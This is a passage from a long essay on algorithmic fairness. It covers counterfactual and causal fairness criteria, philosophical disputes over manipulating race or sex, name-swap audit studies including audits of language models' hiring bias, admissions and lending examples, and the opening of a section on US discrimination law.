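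The way researchers build fair predictors makes counterfactual fairness and parity look more alike than they are. When researchers fit a causal model, they usually assume that background factors are independent of the protected attribute. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* shows that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model will satisfy parity on the data the model fits, even if the model is wrong about the causes. Rosenblatt and Witter's test found no sign that the law-school predictor based on estimated knowledge violated parity, but this is largely to be expected from how it was built. The predictor based on what remained of students' grades and LSAT scores after allowing for race and sex clearly failed the test. What remained must therefore still have varied with race or sex, so it could not have been the independent background factors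 that the method was supposed to recover.

### Causal equal protection

Some philosophers combine the two approaches on purpose. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a criminal trial as a classifier that sorts defendants into the convicted and the acquitted. Let C = 1 mean a conviction and Y = 0 mean that the defendant is innocent. For innocent people, equalised odds requires P(C = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) to be the same in each group a. Causal equal protection replaces the observed values with interventions, and compares

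P(C = 1 | do(A = a), do(Y = 0))

for a = 0 and a = 1.

Di Bello and colleagues' criterion requires that race or another socially important trait not cause innocent people to face a greater risk of conviction. They limit it to such traits because they see nothing unfair in someone's shoe size exposing them to suspicion after the police find a footprint.

Causal criteria replace observation with intervention partly because error rates can be unequal by accident. Suppose courts treat youth as evidence of violent crime, and because of past migration, Muslims are younger than Christians on average in one county and older in another. Innocent Muslims will be convicted more often than innocent Christians in the first county and less often in the second, even though no court considers religion and religion does not affect anyone's age.

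Error rates can also be equal by accident. Suppose a jury convicts innocent white defendants 10 per cent of the time on weak evidence and 20 per cent on strong evidence, and convicts innocent Black defendants 10 percentage points more often in each case. Prosecutors bring white people to trial only on strong evidence, but Black people on weak evidence too. If every innocent Black defendant faces weak evidence, the jury will convict 20 per cent of innocent defendants of each race. The rates are equal even though both the prosecutors and the jury are biased, and each innocent Black defendant is twice as likely to be convicted as an innocent white defendant would be on the same evidence.

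Di Bello and colleagues modify counterfactual fairness because they think it prohibits too much. If discrimination makes some people poorer and poverty leads a few of them to commit burglary, then race has causally influenced the convictions of those who leave fingerprints. They think this is an injustice in society but not in the trial, because the defendants were convicted for what they did. Their principle therefore fixes Y, actual guilt, by intervention, which removes any influence that passes through guilt. This leaves in place any influence through evidence that merely predicts crime, such as growing up around violence. If race or poverty affects who grows up around violence, using that upbringing as evidence of guilt violates the principle.

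The principle applies to the combined effect of all the remaining routes, not to each route separately, so it can require a court to consider race. Suppose segregation means that innocent Black people more often live near crime scenes and are therefore seen there more often by witnesses. Di Bello and colleagues would have the court admit the testimony but reduce its weight against Black defendants by just enough to offset the extra exposure. Rule 2 corrects incomes in much the same way.

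Di Bello and colleagues leave open whether the principle extends beyond trials. In the loan example, it would compare the chances of refusal for people who would repay. Intervening on repayment doesn't alter anyone's income, so under Rule 1 the chance of refusal is 50 per cent with A set to 1 and 25 per cent with A set to 0. Under Rule 2 it is 25 per cent in both cases. Rule 1 therefore violates the principle, although it has never refused anyone who would repay. The violation depends on hypothetical people who earn 30 or 40 and repay anyway, and the example contains no such people. That makes the extension to lending questionable, at least where the evidence determines the outcome as completely as income does here.

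The principle also protects individuals less than its motivation suggests. Di Bello and colleagues criticise equalised odds for not tracking whether individuals have a legitimate complaint, but their formula compares averages too. If the recruiter's applicants were all equally well qualified, the risk of rejection would be 50 per cent whether sex was set to male or female. The recruiter would satisfy the principle, even though every woman rejected would have been hired had she been a man. To rule this out, the formula would have to compare risks for people with the same background factors, which an auditor usually cannot observe.

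## Whether race or sex can be changed while all else stays the same

Causal criteria depend on what would have happened to someone if their race or sex had been different. In the loan example this change is easy to make, because A is a number in an equation and can be switched from 1 to 0. For a real applicant, it is less clear what the change would involve. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states the usual requirement that, to find out whether race caused someone to be treated worse, we must ask what would have happened had "their race and only their race" been different. Several critics think no such change is possible, even in imagination.

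Some statisticians count something as a cause only if an experimenter could impose it as a treatment, and nobody can assign people a race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, bases her own objection on what race is. She regards the practical objection as the wrong one, because there are ways around the practical limit. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a newspaper free. Researchers do something similar when they send employers matching applications under different names.

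### Causes and constituents

Kohler-Hausmann is a constructivist about race. On this view, history and social practice, rather than biology, created racial categories through slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation. The categories are real and have effects. Being Black in the United States means occupying a position in that social system, and skin colour and names are only signs of the position. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an experiment that changes only the sign reduces race to something like freckles. If the experimenter also changes what the sign stands for, the two people being compared are no longer otherwise identical.

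Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this argument at causal diagrams. The diagrams assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without changing the others. In the usual model of admissions at Berkeley, for example, an analyst isolates the direct effect of sex by overriding the link from sex to department and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This makes sense only if sex would still mean the same thing to an admissions committee without that link.

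Religion shows why that might be false. Attending Sunday Mass, accepting the authority of the Pope and believing in the resurrection make Catholicism the religion it is. They are constituents of it, as hydrogen atoms are of water, and a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water. If a modeller instead treated these practices and beliefs as effects and drew arrows to them from "Catholic", modularity would imply that every Catholic could be sent to a Saturday service at a synagogue while Catholicism and its other effects stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but they claim that the category would change if the practice disappeared.

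### The mathematics example

Their central example is the choice of mathematics as a subject, which they discuss in connection with Berkeley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it as a case about hiring programmers.

1. An employer trains a program on the records of past programmers, leaving out their sex. The program learns that people who took a mathematics degree tend to do well, and recommends applicants who have one.
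2. The program is blind to sex. In a causal diagram, sex influences the choice of degree and the degree influences the recommendation, so sex has no direct effect.
3. The link between sex and mathematics is not an accident. Schools and families steer boys towards the subject and girls away from it, and people think of it as male. In the authors' phrase, "math is a male-y thing".
4. Being someone whom others steer towards or away from mathematics is part of what it is, socially, to be a man or a woman. A program that rewards the degree is therefore already responding to part of sex.
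5. To test for a direct effect, the employer needs a woman who is identical to a male mathematics graduate except for her sex. She can have the same degree, but she will have taken it against expectations. If the employer also imagines for her the encouragement that he received, it removes part of what being a woman consists of.

The argument depends on its fourth step, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support by asking why anyone objects to sex discrimination in particular. Suppose an admissions officer turns down people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it does not call for a special law. It would if people with attached earlobes were regularly pushed out of some subjects and into others. They conclude that the patterns a causal diagram shows as effects of sex are part of the category the law protects.

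The earlobe case establishes that sex matters morally because of these patterns, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the patterns are parts of sex rather than its effects. The deaths a disease causes can be the reason it deserves research money without being part of the disease.

The objection also applies to some causal criteria more than others. A test for a direct effect changes the applicant's sex while holding the degree fixed, which the critics say cannot be done cleanly. Counterfactual fairness lets the degree change too, and the employer's program probably fails that criterion because some of the women it rejects would have studied mathematics had they been men. Constructivists and users of the criterion would therefore object to the same program. They still disagree about the counterfactual twin, who must share background factors such as training and health with the original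 person, because a constructivist will ask how much of either would be the same in another group.

### Stating a theory of race

People who use counterfactuals about race seldom say what they take race to be. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, think they should, and describe three positions: races are biological kinds tied to ancestry and region, races do not exist, or races are products of history and power (constructivism). They argue that someone who denies that races exist has nothing to vary. Constructivists, they argue, keep the concept in order to fight injustice, so race is "arguably" not open to variation apart from that purpose. This leaves the biological view, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

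The argument from constructivism needs more support, because counterfactuals about social constructions can make sense. Money is a social construction, and we can sensibly ask whether a bank would have lent to someone who had more of it. Kasirzadeh and Smart also wrongly describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same.

Their practical demand still holds despite these objections. They list ten kinds of question that anyone who relies on the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" should answer. Some concern race itself, including what the modeller thinks it is, why, and whom the modeller consulted. Others concern the comparison, such as which facts about Nora stay fixed and what justifies fixing them. Another is whether the answer would change under a different method of evaluating counterfactuals, for example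 looking at the most similar imaginable situation in which Nora is not Latina. No measure of similarity is neutral here. A Nora with the same address and school is closer to the real one in some respects, a Nora with the address and school that a white family would probably have had is closer in others, and the two may get different decisions.

### Complexity and matching

Silva criticizes what he calls a "zombie" argument, that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and nobody has defined an intervention that controls all of them. The conclusion does not follow, since interest rates affect house prices even though nobody can define a single intervention on "the economy". Silva's objection applies to anyone who infers from the difficulty of the experiment that race has no effects, but it does not answer Kohler-Hausmann, who insists that race has effects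 and denies only that isolating a "treatment effect of race" identifies discrimination.

Another way to avoid imaginary changes is to compare real people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes matching members of two groups who are alike except in the protected attribute, and checking predictive parity and equalised odds among the matched people. This removes some misleading differences between groups, but someone has to choose the features to match on. Matching the loan applicants by income pairs Q1 with P0, and Rule 1 refuses both. Matching them by U instead pairs Q1 with P1, whom Rule 1 approves. Matching by income treats income as separate from group membership. A constructivist might reply that lower pay is part of group membership, in which case two people with equal incomes differ in more than their group.

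### Changing the signal

Weinberger (2023) gives the most developed reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Weinberger accepts that experimenters do not change anyone's race, but argues that they can still learn how race affects the decision by changing a signal of race, such as the name on a CV.

An ordinary intervention on a signal, such as an applicant's name, cuts its connection with the category, such as race, as when someone assigns names at random. A signal manipulation gives the signal the value it would have had if the category had been different. For example, the applicant remains Black, but the employer reads a name that a white applicant would plausibly have had. This test works only because names carry information about race outside the experiment.

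Experimenters therefore have to choose names with care. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with stereotypically Black or white names. They used birth records to see which names were more common in each group, then surveyed people to see which race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome were disproportionately African-American names in the records, but respondents did not identify them as such, so the researchers left them out.

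Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. It is a social fact that an original is worth much more than a near-perfect copy, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes. But a dealer could list an original as a forgery and record the offers. This would still show how authenticity affects price, even though only the label changed. A study of traffic stops applied the same idea without altering anyone's appearance, by comparing racial disparities in stops by day with those at night, on the assumption that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark.

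The method breaks down when the signals of race or sex have no clear limit. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, with the original words and gestures. Many spectators reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one. Clinton's sex may still have counted against her, because audiences read a smile differently on a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. But once the experimenters start adjusting gestures, it is hard to know where to stop, and they end up comparing how people treat male and female politicians in general. Kohler-Hausmann makes the same point with a man and a woman who attend interviews in identical skirts, since a skirt means something different on a man.

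Weinberger concedes all this and concludes that causal tests work best for narrow questions in controlled settings. A written application provides such a setting if only the manipulated signal reveals the applicant's race. Weinberger also concedes that manipulating signals of race cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

### Swapping names on applications

The dispute has practical consequences for experiments with names, known as audit or correspondence studies. In one of the largest, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names to 108 of the biggest American companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

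Language models are easier to audit in one respect, because a researcher can submit the same CV twice to a model that has no memory of the first attempt. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given hiring threshold, these differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

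Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid bias seemed to remove it. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to select only the top candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black applicants over white applicants and women over men. Their models included GPT-4o, which the other study also tested. Because the direction of the effect can change with the instructions, an auditor should attribute it to the whole set-up and not report it as a fixed property of the model.

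Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable, but denies that they isolate race from everything else. If a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high-school diploma, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse, because American cities have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods. The researcher could name a mostly white school on both CVs, or an integrated one, but then the Black applicant becomes unusual in another way. Each choice relies on knowledge of how race works and a judgement about which similarities should count. She thinks the results persuade people because nearly everyone agrees that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response.

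A name also conveys more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite experiments in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's class and criminal record. Researchers often try to remove such beliefs from the estimate to isolate the effect of race. But if the beliefs are part of what people perceive when they perceive race, removing them discards part of the effect. Researchers may have a good reason to discard it, for example that an employer may fairly consider a criminal record. That reason is moral, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object when researchers present the removal as a statistical correction.

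### What it means when the name makes no difference

If swapping names does not change the decisions, the auditor has learned that this signal made no difference on average in files like these. This is evidence against a common and serious form of discrimination. However, the average can hide effects that cancel out. Kline and colleagues found no significant overall gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others women.

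A null result also doesn't rule out disparities from features that race or sex has shaped. Rule 1 would pass any name-swap test because it uses only income, but its 25-point gap between the groups would remain. The program that favors mathematics degrees would also pass. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race or sex from cues as slight as a college affiliation, so a model may still detect them after the name is replaced.

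The hardest cases are those in which identical entries in a file are not equally good evidence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study of prosecutors who charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when the alleged offences and past arrests were similar. The researchers took this as evidence that race had little effect on the charging decisions. But if, to use invented figures, police made an arrest for one in five offences by Black people and one in ten by white people, two past arrests would suggest about 10 offences by a Black suspect and 20 by a white one. A prosecutor who treated these two suspects alike because their records matched would be overlooking a probable difference in their conduct. Finding that prosecutors ignored race does not settle whether this is fair, because that depends on what they ought to take into account.

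### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Some critics conclude from these arguments that a criterion that treats race or sex as a label in the data misrepresents what they are, so whether an algorithm satisfies such a criterion has no bearing on fairness between real groups. Others conclude only that each criterion rests on a contestable view of race or sex, which its users have to state and defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both conclusions without choosing between them.

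The arguments support the weak conclusion. Even if being steered away from mathematics is part of being a woman, an employer can still receive the same application under a man's name and respond differently, and that difference would still be a reason for complaint. Constructivists rely on such evidence themselves. Kohler-Hausmann wrote in 2019 that the counterfactual model of discrimination "is wrong", but in the same article she allows researchers to keep using audits and regressions if they interpret them differently. In 2024 she and Hu wrote that they do not think empirical tests of discrimination are impossible or misguided. They argue that the tests need a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment is just, given what race is.

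Weinberger, on the other side of the debate, ends up close to this position. Weinberger justifies looking only at the influence that bypasses an applicant's qualifications by appealing to a "substantive normative assumption" that an employer does not discriminate merely by considering qualifications. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the result of an audit a causal effect of race. Weinberger has the better case on that point, at least for written applications, since an applicant's claim of discrimination would be much weaker if the employer would have treated a white applicant with the same file the same way.

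Even under the weak conclusion, both sides of the loan dispute have more to justify. A lender that defends Rule 1 by saying group membership has no direct effect must explain why it counts low pay as a consequence of membership rather than part of it. An applicant who says low pay is part of membership must still show that the lender did wrong, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that acting on a constituent of race or sex is not always wrongful.

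## Whether a fair procedure produces fair outcomes

Even if a lender and its critics agree on what counts as an influence of group membership, and the lender removes it, the disadvantaged group may be no better off. Removing the influence can even hurt the people it was meant to protect, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), using COMPAS risk scores from Broward County. The scores ignore sex, and women there reoffended less often than men with similar records. Among defendants with a score of 7, more than 60 per cent of the men reoffended but fewer than 50 per cent of the women. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5, so a court that used the same cutoff for both sexes would detain some women while releasing more dangerous men. If the scores took account of sex, the court could detain fewer people, particularly women, without endangering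 the public.

Blindness had the opposite effect with the lender that knew only each applicant's group, where it protected Q2 and Q3. So blindness helps a group only if accurate information about membership would count against its members. Causal criteria can remove more of the attribute's influence than blindness does, but they don't reliably help either.

### Admission by lottery

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a racial group that has had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers both their preparation for college and their test scores. The college sees only race and test score. It wants students who will graduate, and it wants more students from the disadvantaged group, though members of its admissions committee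 may disagree about how much the second goal matters. The value of admitting someone is

u = P(graduates if admitted) + λ,

where λ is a bonus, zero or more, that applies only to the disadvantaged group. If λ is 0.25, a member of that group with a 50 per cent chance of graduating counts as much as another applicant with a 75 per cent chance. A rule is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could use another rule, within the same number of places, that is better for every value of λ. The whole committee would then prefer the other rule.

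For each of five causal criteria, the researchers calculated the best admissions rule that satisfied it. In every case, another rule would have given the college both more graduates and a more diverse class. Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

1. People with the same score would have had various scores in the other group, so the college cannot identify an applicant's twin. The criterion therefore requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of their possible twins.
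2. Take the applicants with the highest chance, say 90 per cent. Their possible twins must average 90 per cent and none can exceed it, so all of them have exactly 90 per cent.
3. In this model a twin could have any score at all. Everyone in the other group therefore has a 90 per cent chance.
4. The possible twins of everyone in the first group belong to that other group, so everyone in the first group has a 90 per cent chance too.
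5. The college has places for only half the applicants, so the shared chance has to be 50 per cent.

This lottery would admit about 16,700 members of the disadvantaged group. The model's equations imply that about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted would graduate. If the college instead took the top-scoring half of each group, it would admit just as many disadvantaged students and have more graduates, because scores help to predict graduation. It could even give the disadvantaged group slightly more places and still have more graduates than under the lottery. More information would not necessarily help the college. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race had no influence on age, counterfactual fairness would let it select only by age.

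The other criteria fail for a different reason. Any rule that is not dominated sets a threshold for each group and admits the people above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one threshold determines the other. But counterfactual equalised odds, for example, requires the groups to have equal admission rates both among people who would graduate if admitted and among people who would not. The college can choose its threshold to meet one of these conditions, but will then meet the other only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this coincidence does not occur for "almost every" distribution of applicants, in the sense that a dart almost never hits the exact centre of the board. The same argument applies to ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not peculiar to causal criteria.

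Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding because it imposes a single condition, that equal shares of the rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. A rule can sometimes meet this condition without being dominated. A follow-up, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), concludes more cautiously that fairness definitions of these kinds "typically" lead to dominated rules.

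### How much the theorem proves

Rule 2 in the loan example is counterfactually fair and is not dominated. It approves six people, of whom five repay and three belong to the disadvantaged group. No rule that makes six loans could get more than five repaid, and lending to a fourth disadvantaged applicant would mean giving up a loan that would be repaid. The theorem does not apply to Rule 2 because group membership lowers everyone's income by the same 10,000, so each applicant has one definite twin and the lender can set thresholds of 50 and 40. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect it to be rare, since race probably affects different people's test scores by different amounts. They are probably right, which is a problem for counterfactual fairness because, without the exception, a decision-maker can use only information that the attribute does not influence.

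The theorem concerns rules that satisfy a criterion exactly, and it does not establish how much a decision-maker loses. A decision-maker using a rule that nearly satisfies the criterion might lose very little.

It also compares rules only by graduation and diversity. A committee member who believed that the college owes twins the same decision would not share the unanimous preference for another rule. Similarly, a ban on coerced confessions may lead to fewer correct convictions, but few people think this refutes the ban. This defence works for someone who values the equal treatment of twins for its own sake, but not for someone who adopted the criterion to help the disadvantaged group, because another rule would admit more members of that group and produce more graduates.

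Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions suggests another reply. Counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions. A college can make a fair prediction of each applicant's grades, then add other aims when it decides, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds. The final decisions need not satisfy the criterion, so the theorem would not apply to them. In the admissions example, however, the prediction would be useless because, by the same averaging argument, a counterfactually fair prediction based on race and test score alone would be identical for every applicant.

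### Correcting the goal instead of the rule

Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather the college include diversity in its goals and pursue them without a fairness constraint. That leaves open how large the bonus for diversity should be. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) offer a way to choose it in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*. The decision-maker first picks the "essential features", which would be legitimate grounds for a decision even if they correlated strongly with the protected attribute. The paper calls a goal unfair if a decision-maker who knew those features could pursue it better by also learning the attribute, because that decision-maker has a reason to look for proxies for it.

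If income is the essential feature in the loan example, a lender that wants repayment gains nothing by learning an applicant's group, so its goal is fair and it can use Rule 1. If U is the essential feature, a lender that knows U is 1 still gains by learning the group, since P1 would repay and Q1 would not. Its goal is unfair, and correcting that goal for the underpayment leads to Rule 2. Choosing the essential features therefore involves the same moral judgement as choosing which causal routes to forbid, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge.

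They tested the idea on 100,000 simulated applicants to a mathematics department that admits half of them. The essential feature was an admissions test. To make the goal fair, they had to deduct 0.07 from the value of admitting each majority applicant.

| | Original goal | Corrected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

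The department admits 2,057 more minority students and produces 97 fewer graduates overall. Only 394 more minority students graduate, so the benefit to the rest depends on what a year or two at university without a degree is worth to them. The displaced majority students would not have done much better, since the number of majority graduates falls by 491, or about one for every four places lost.

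### Equal rates from an unfair procedure

A decision-maker can satisfy an outcome criterion for bad reasons. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine an admissions committee that can see applicants' true abilities but cares only about admitting members of one group. The committee must satisfy a form of equalised odds, which requires that applicants of equal ability have the same chance of admission whatever their group. Both groups have the same average ability, but abilities in the favoured group are less spread out. The committee therefore does best by using ability as a proxy for group membership. It admits everyone of middling ability, where the favoured group is concentrated, and rejects both the weakest and the most brilliant applicants. This obeys the constraint, yet the committee admits about 76 per cent of the favoured group and 60 per cent of the other.

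*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* tests more ordinary cases experimentally. Its measure of procedural fairness compares how a model treats similar people in different groups. The researchers take 100 pairs of people, one from each group, whose files are as alike as possible. A method called SHAP explains the model's prediction for each person by dividing it into amounts contributed by each feature. A statistical test then compares the two groups' explanations and produces a p-value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference between them.

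The researchers used one synthetic dataset and six real ones, including the Adult census records, the COMPAS data and a survey of law students. They first trained models with a penalty for explaining similar people's predictions differently. The average p-value rose from 0.16 to 0.92, accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.5 per cent, and the average gap between groups in positive predictions narrowed from 19 to 12 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, the gap widened slightly, from 24 to 26 points, although the procedure became fairer by their measure.

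They then compared cases with bias in the data, the procedure, both or neither. They made unbiased versions of the real data with a method that removes information about the group. They made the procedure unfair by reversing the penalty, so that training rewarded a model for reaching decisions about similar people in different ways. The averages below are over all the datasets used in each experiment.

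| Where the bias was | Average gap in positive predictions (points) | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.2 and 5 |
| Data only | 10 | 0.4 and 26 |
| Procedure only | 33 | 12 and 47 |
| Both | 23 | 15 and 34 |

When both the data and the procedure were fair, the outcomes were nearly equal. The researchers conclude that an unfair procedure matters more than biased data. The experiment is poor evidence for this, because they chose how strongly to reward unfairness and generally rewarded it more when the data were unbiased. That choice may also explain why the gap was smaller when the data were biased and the procedure was unfair than when only the procedure was unfair.

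Biases in opposite directions cancelled out. The researchers adjusted the weight on group membership by hand in simple models. As they shifted it in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap in outcomes between groups shrank, then grew again in the other direction. Three standard methods for equalising outcomes did much the same thing automatically. They reduced the gaps, but the procedures stayed unfair by the researchers' measure, and became less fair than before on the COMPAS and law-student data. In each case the model had started to favour the disadvantaged group.

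Rule 2 would also fail this procedural test, because it treats P0 and Q1 differently even though their incomes are identical. Yet under counterfactual fairness, Rule 2 is a fair procedure and Rule 1 is not. The experiments show that equal outcomes often require treating people with similar files differently. Whether that makes the procedure unfair depends on whether people with similar files are alike in the ways that matter.

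### Applicants with the same risk and different histories

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that such people are often not alike. Their example is a mortgage lender whose software predicts default accurately and treats equal risks equally, whatever an applicant's race or sex. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she had no affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. The software refuses all three, along with a fourth applicant who is just as likely to default but has suffered no comparable injustice.

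Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the procedure is unjust as well as the result, because the software treats the fourth applicant and the other three as like cases when they are not. Accuracy does not reveal this mistake, because unjust social conditions affect both what is in a person's file and whether that person defaults. Software can therefore predict well without containing any information about the injustice. As long as the conditions last, the predictions will remain accurate, and decisions based on them will help sustain the conditions.

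They therefore propose a wider standard, under which a procedure must account for how injustice makes people's cases different. People who rely on software must also examine its results critically. When the evidence is very uncertain, they should suspend belief and look for more information instead of acting on a score.

In the loan example, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would distinguish Q1 from P0, because only Q1 earns 40 as a result of being underpaid. That is a real moral difference, but it doesn't settle what the lender should do. It gives Q1 a claim against the employers, and perhaps against a society that tolerates them. A loan that Q1 cannot repay is a poor way to meet that claim. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach can accept this, because they say it may often be better to change laws and institutions than to adjust an algorithm. Their argument is stronger as a reason not to regard the two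 refusals as equally innocent than as a reason to reverse one of them.

### Repairing only the objectionable links

Tang and colleagues propose building the moral difference into the model by dividing the causal links that produce the data into objectionable and neutral ones. Predictions should then rely only on the neutral links. An objectionable link does not have to begin with race or sex, since people also suffer discrimination because of their accent, height or marital status.

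Tang and colleagues object that existing causal methods disturb the neutral links. Those methods usually limit the attribute's total effect along forbidden routes but don't specify how training should meet that limit. Suppose savings predict repayment as well as income does, group membership has no effect on savings, and the only objectionable link is the group's underpayment. A lender could eliminate the group's influence by ignoring income and giving savings extra weight. Applicants with good pay and small savings would then lose out, although nobody had objected to the ordinary role of income or savings. Tang and colleagues call this "disguised procedural unfairness". In a worked example with five variables, they found that two established methods changed the weight of a neutral feature by different amounts, with no evident reason to prefer either change.

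Their own method first fits the model with no fairness constraint, then leaves the neutral links unchanged and feeds a fixed "reference point" into each objectionable one. In the loan example, the objectionable link runs from group to income. If the reference point is A = 0, the lender treats everyone as though employers had paid them at the advantaged group's rate, which gives Rule 2. If it is A = 1, the lender treats everyone as underpaid and approves only P2, P3, Q2 and Q3. Both choices completely remove the group's influence, but setting A = 1 takes away P1's loan without helping Q1.

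To choose between reference points, Tang and colleagues apply Rawls's principle that inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged, which here means A = 0. They present the result as pure procedural justice, but choosing the reference point requires comparing outcomes. Their procedure leads to fairer outcomes partly because they designed it with outcomes in mind, as Rawls does when he applies the principle to the design of institutions.

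Like other causal methods, this one needs a correct model and agreement about which causal links are objectionable. It also predicts what would happen if those links had no effect, but they still affect borrowers' ability to repay. Q1 qualifies for a loan with a corrected income of 50, but would have to repay it from an actual income that is lower.

### Who bears the loss

Silva discusses a business owner who applies for a loan in a community that is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. Customers may stay away, so the risk of default really is higher. A counterfactually fair prediction takes account of how the business would do if the owner belonged to another group, but the owner will still face prejudiced customers. Silva asks whether approving the loan would help the owner.

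If the lender in the loan example gains 5,000 on each repaid loan and loses 20,000 on each default, it makes 25,000 under Rule 1 and 5,000 under Rule 2. Under Rule 2, Q1 also bears the borrower's costs of default. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) argues that the only reasonable way to measure unfairness is by the causal impact of decisions on people's lives. For a college, it compares each group's graduation rate with what the rate would be if the college did not exist. By a similar comparison, Rule 2 may leave Q1 worse off than if there had been no lender.

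Silva considers two ways for lenders to limit the damage. One is to accept disadvantaged applicants who fall just short of the usual threshold, but any particular allowance is hard to justify. The other is to use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and rank everyone else by a counterfactually fair score. In the loan example, the screening would remove Q1, who is certain to default, and the lender would again be following Rule 1.

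He mainly suggests that other people should share the loss. When a bank says that it refuses risky applicants to spare them a struggle with debt, it assumes that they have to bear most of the cost of failure. Governments or charities could provide funds to reduce these applicants' potential losses, and tax incentives could encourage banks to lend to them. Universities that admit underprepared students to a demanding course could let them transfer quickly to a more suitable one. Like subsidies that make it easier to reverse a refusal, these measures change the applicant's circumstances as well as the decision.

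If a fund repaid the lender's 20,000, the lender would have no financial reason to prefer Rule 1, but Q1 would still have a ruined credit record. Protecting Q1 as well would mean cancelling the debt, and if everyone knew this in advance, the loan would really be a grant. A fund is more promising for Silva's business owner, who has a higher risk of failure but is not certain to fail. If prejudice lowered such owners' chance of repaying from 90 to 80 per cent, the fund would have to cover one extra default in every ten loans, and eight of the ten owners would repay.

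## Which kind of fairness discrimination law asks for

Helping an applicant like Q1 may be illegal because Rule 2 uses each applicant's group, which many countries restrict even when the aim is to make up for someone else's discrimination. Rule 1 ignores group membership but approves a smaller share of the disadvantaged group, which can also break the law if the lender can't adequately justify the difference. American lawyers call the first violation disparate treatment and the second disparate impact, and both concepts developed in employment law.

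### Title VII and the Duke Power case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Those words plainly cover an employer who rejects an applicant for being Black. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court decided that the statute also covers some employers who never consider race.

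Duke Power, a company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was closely related to how well people did the work. The Supreme Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because it read Title VII as forbidding practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

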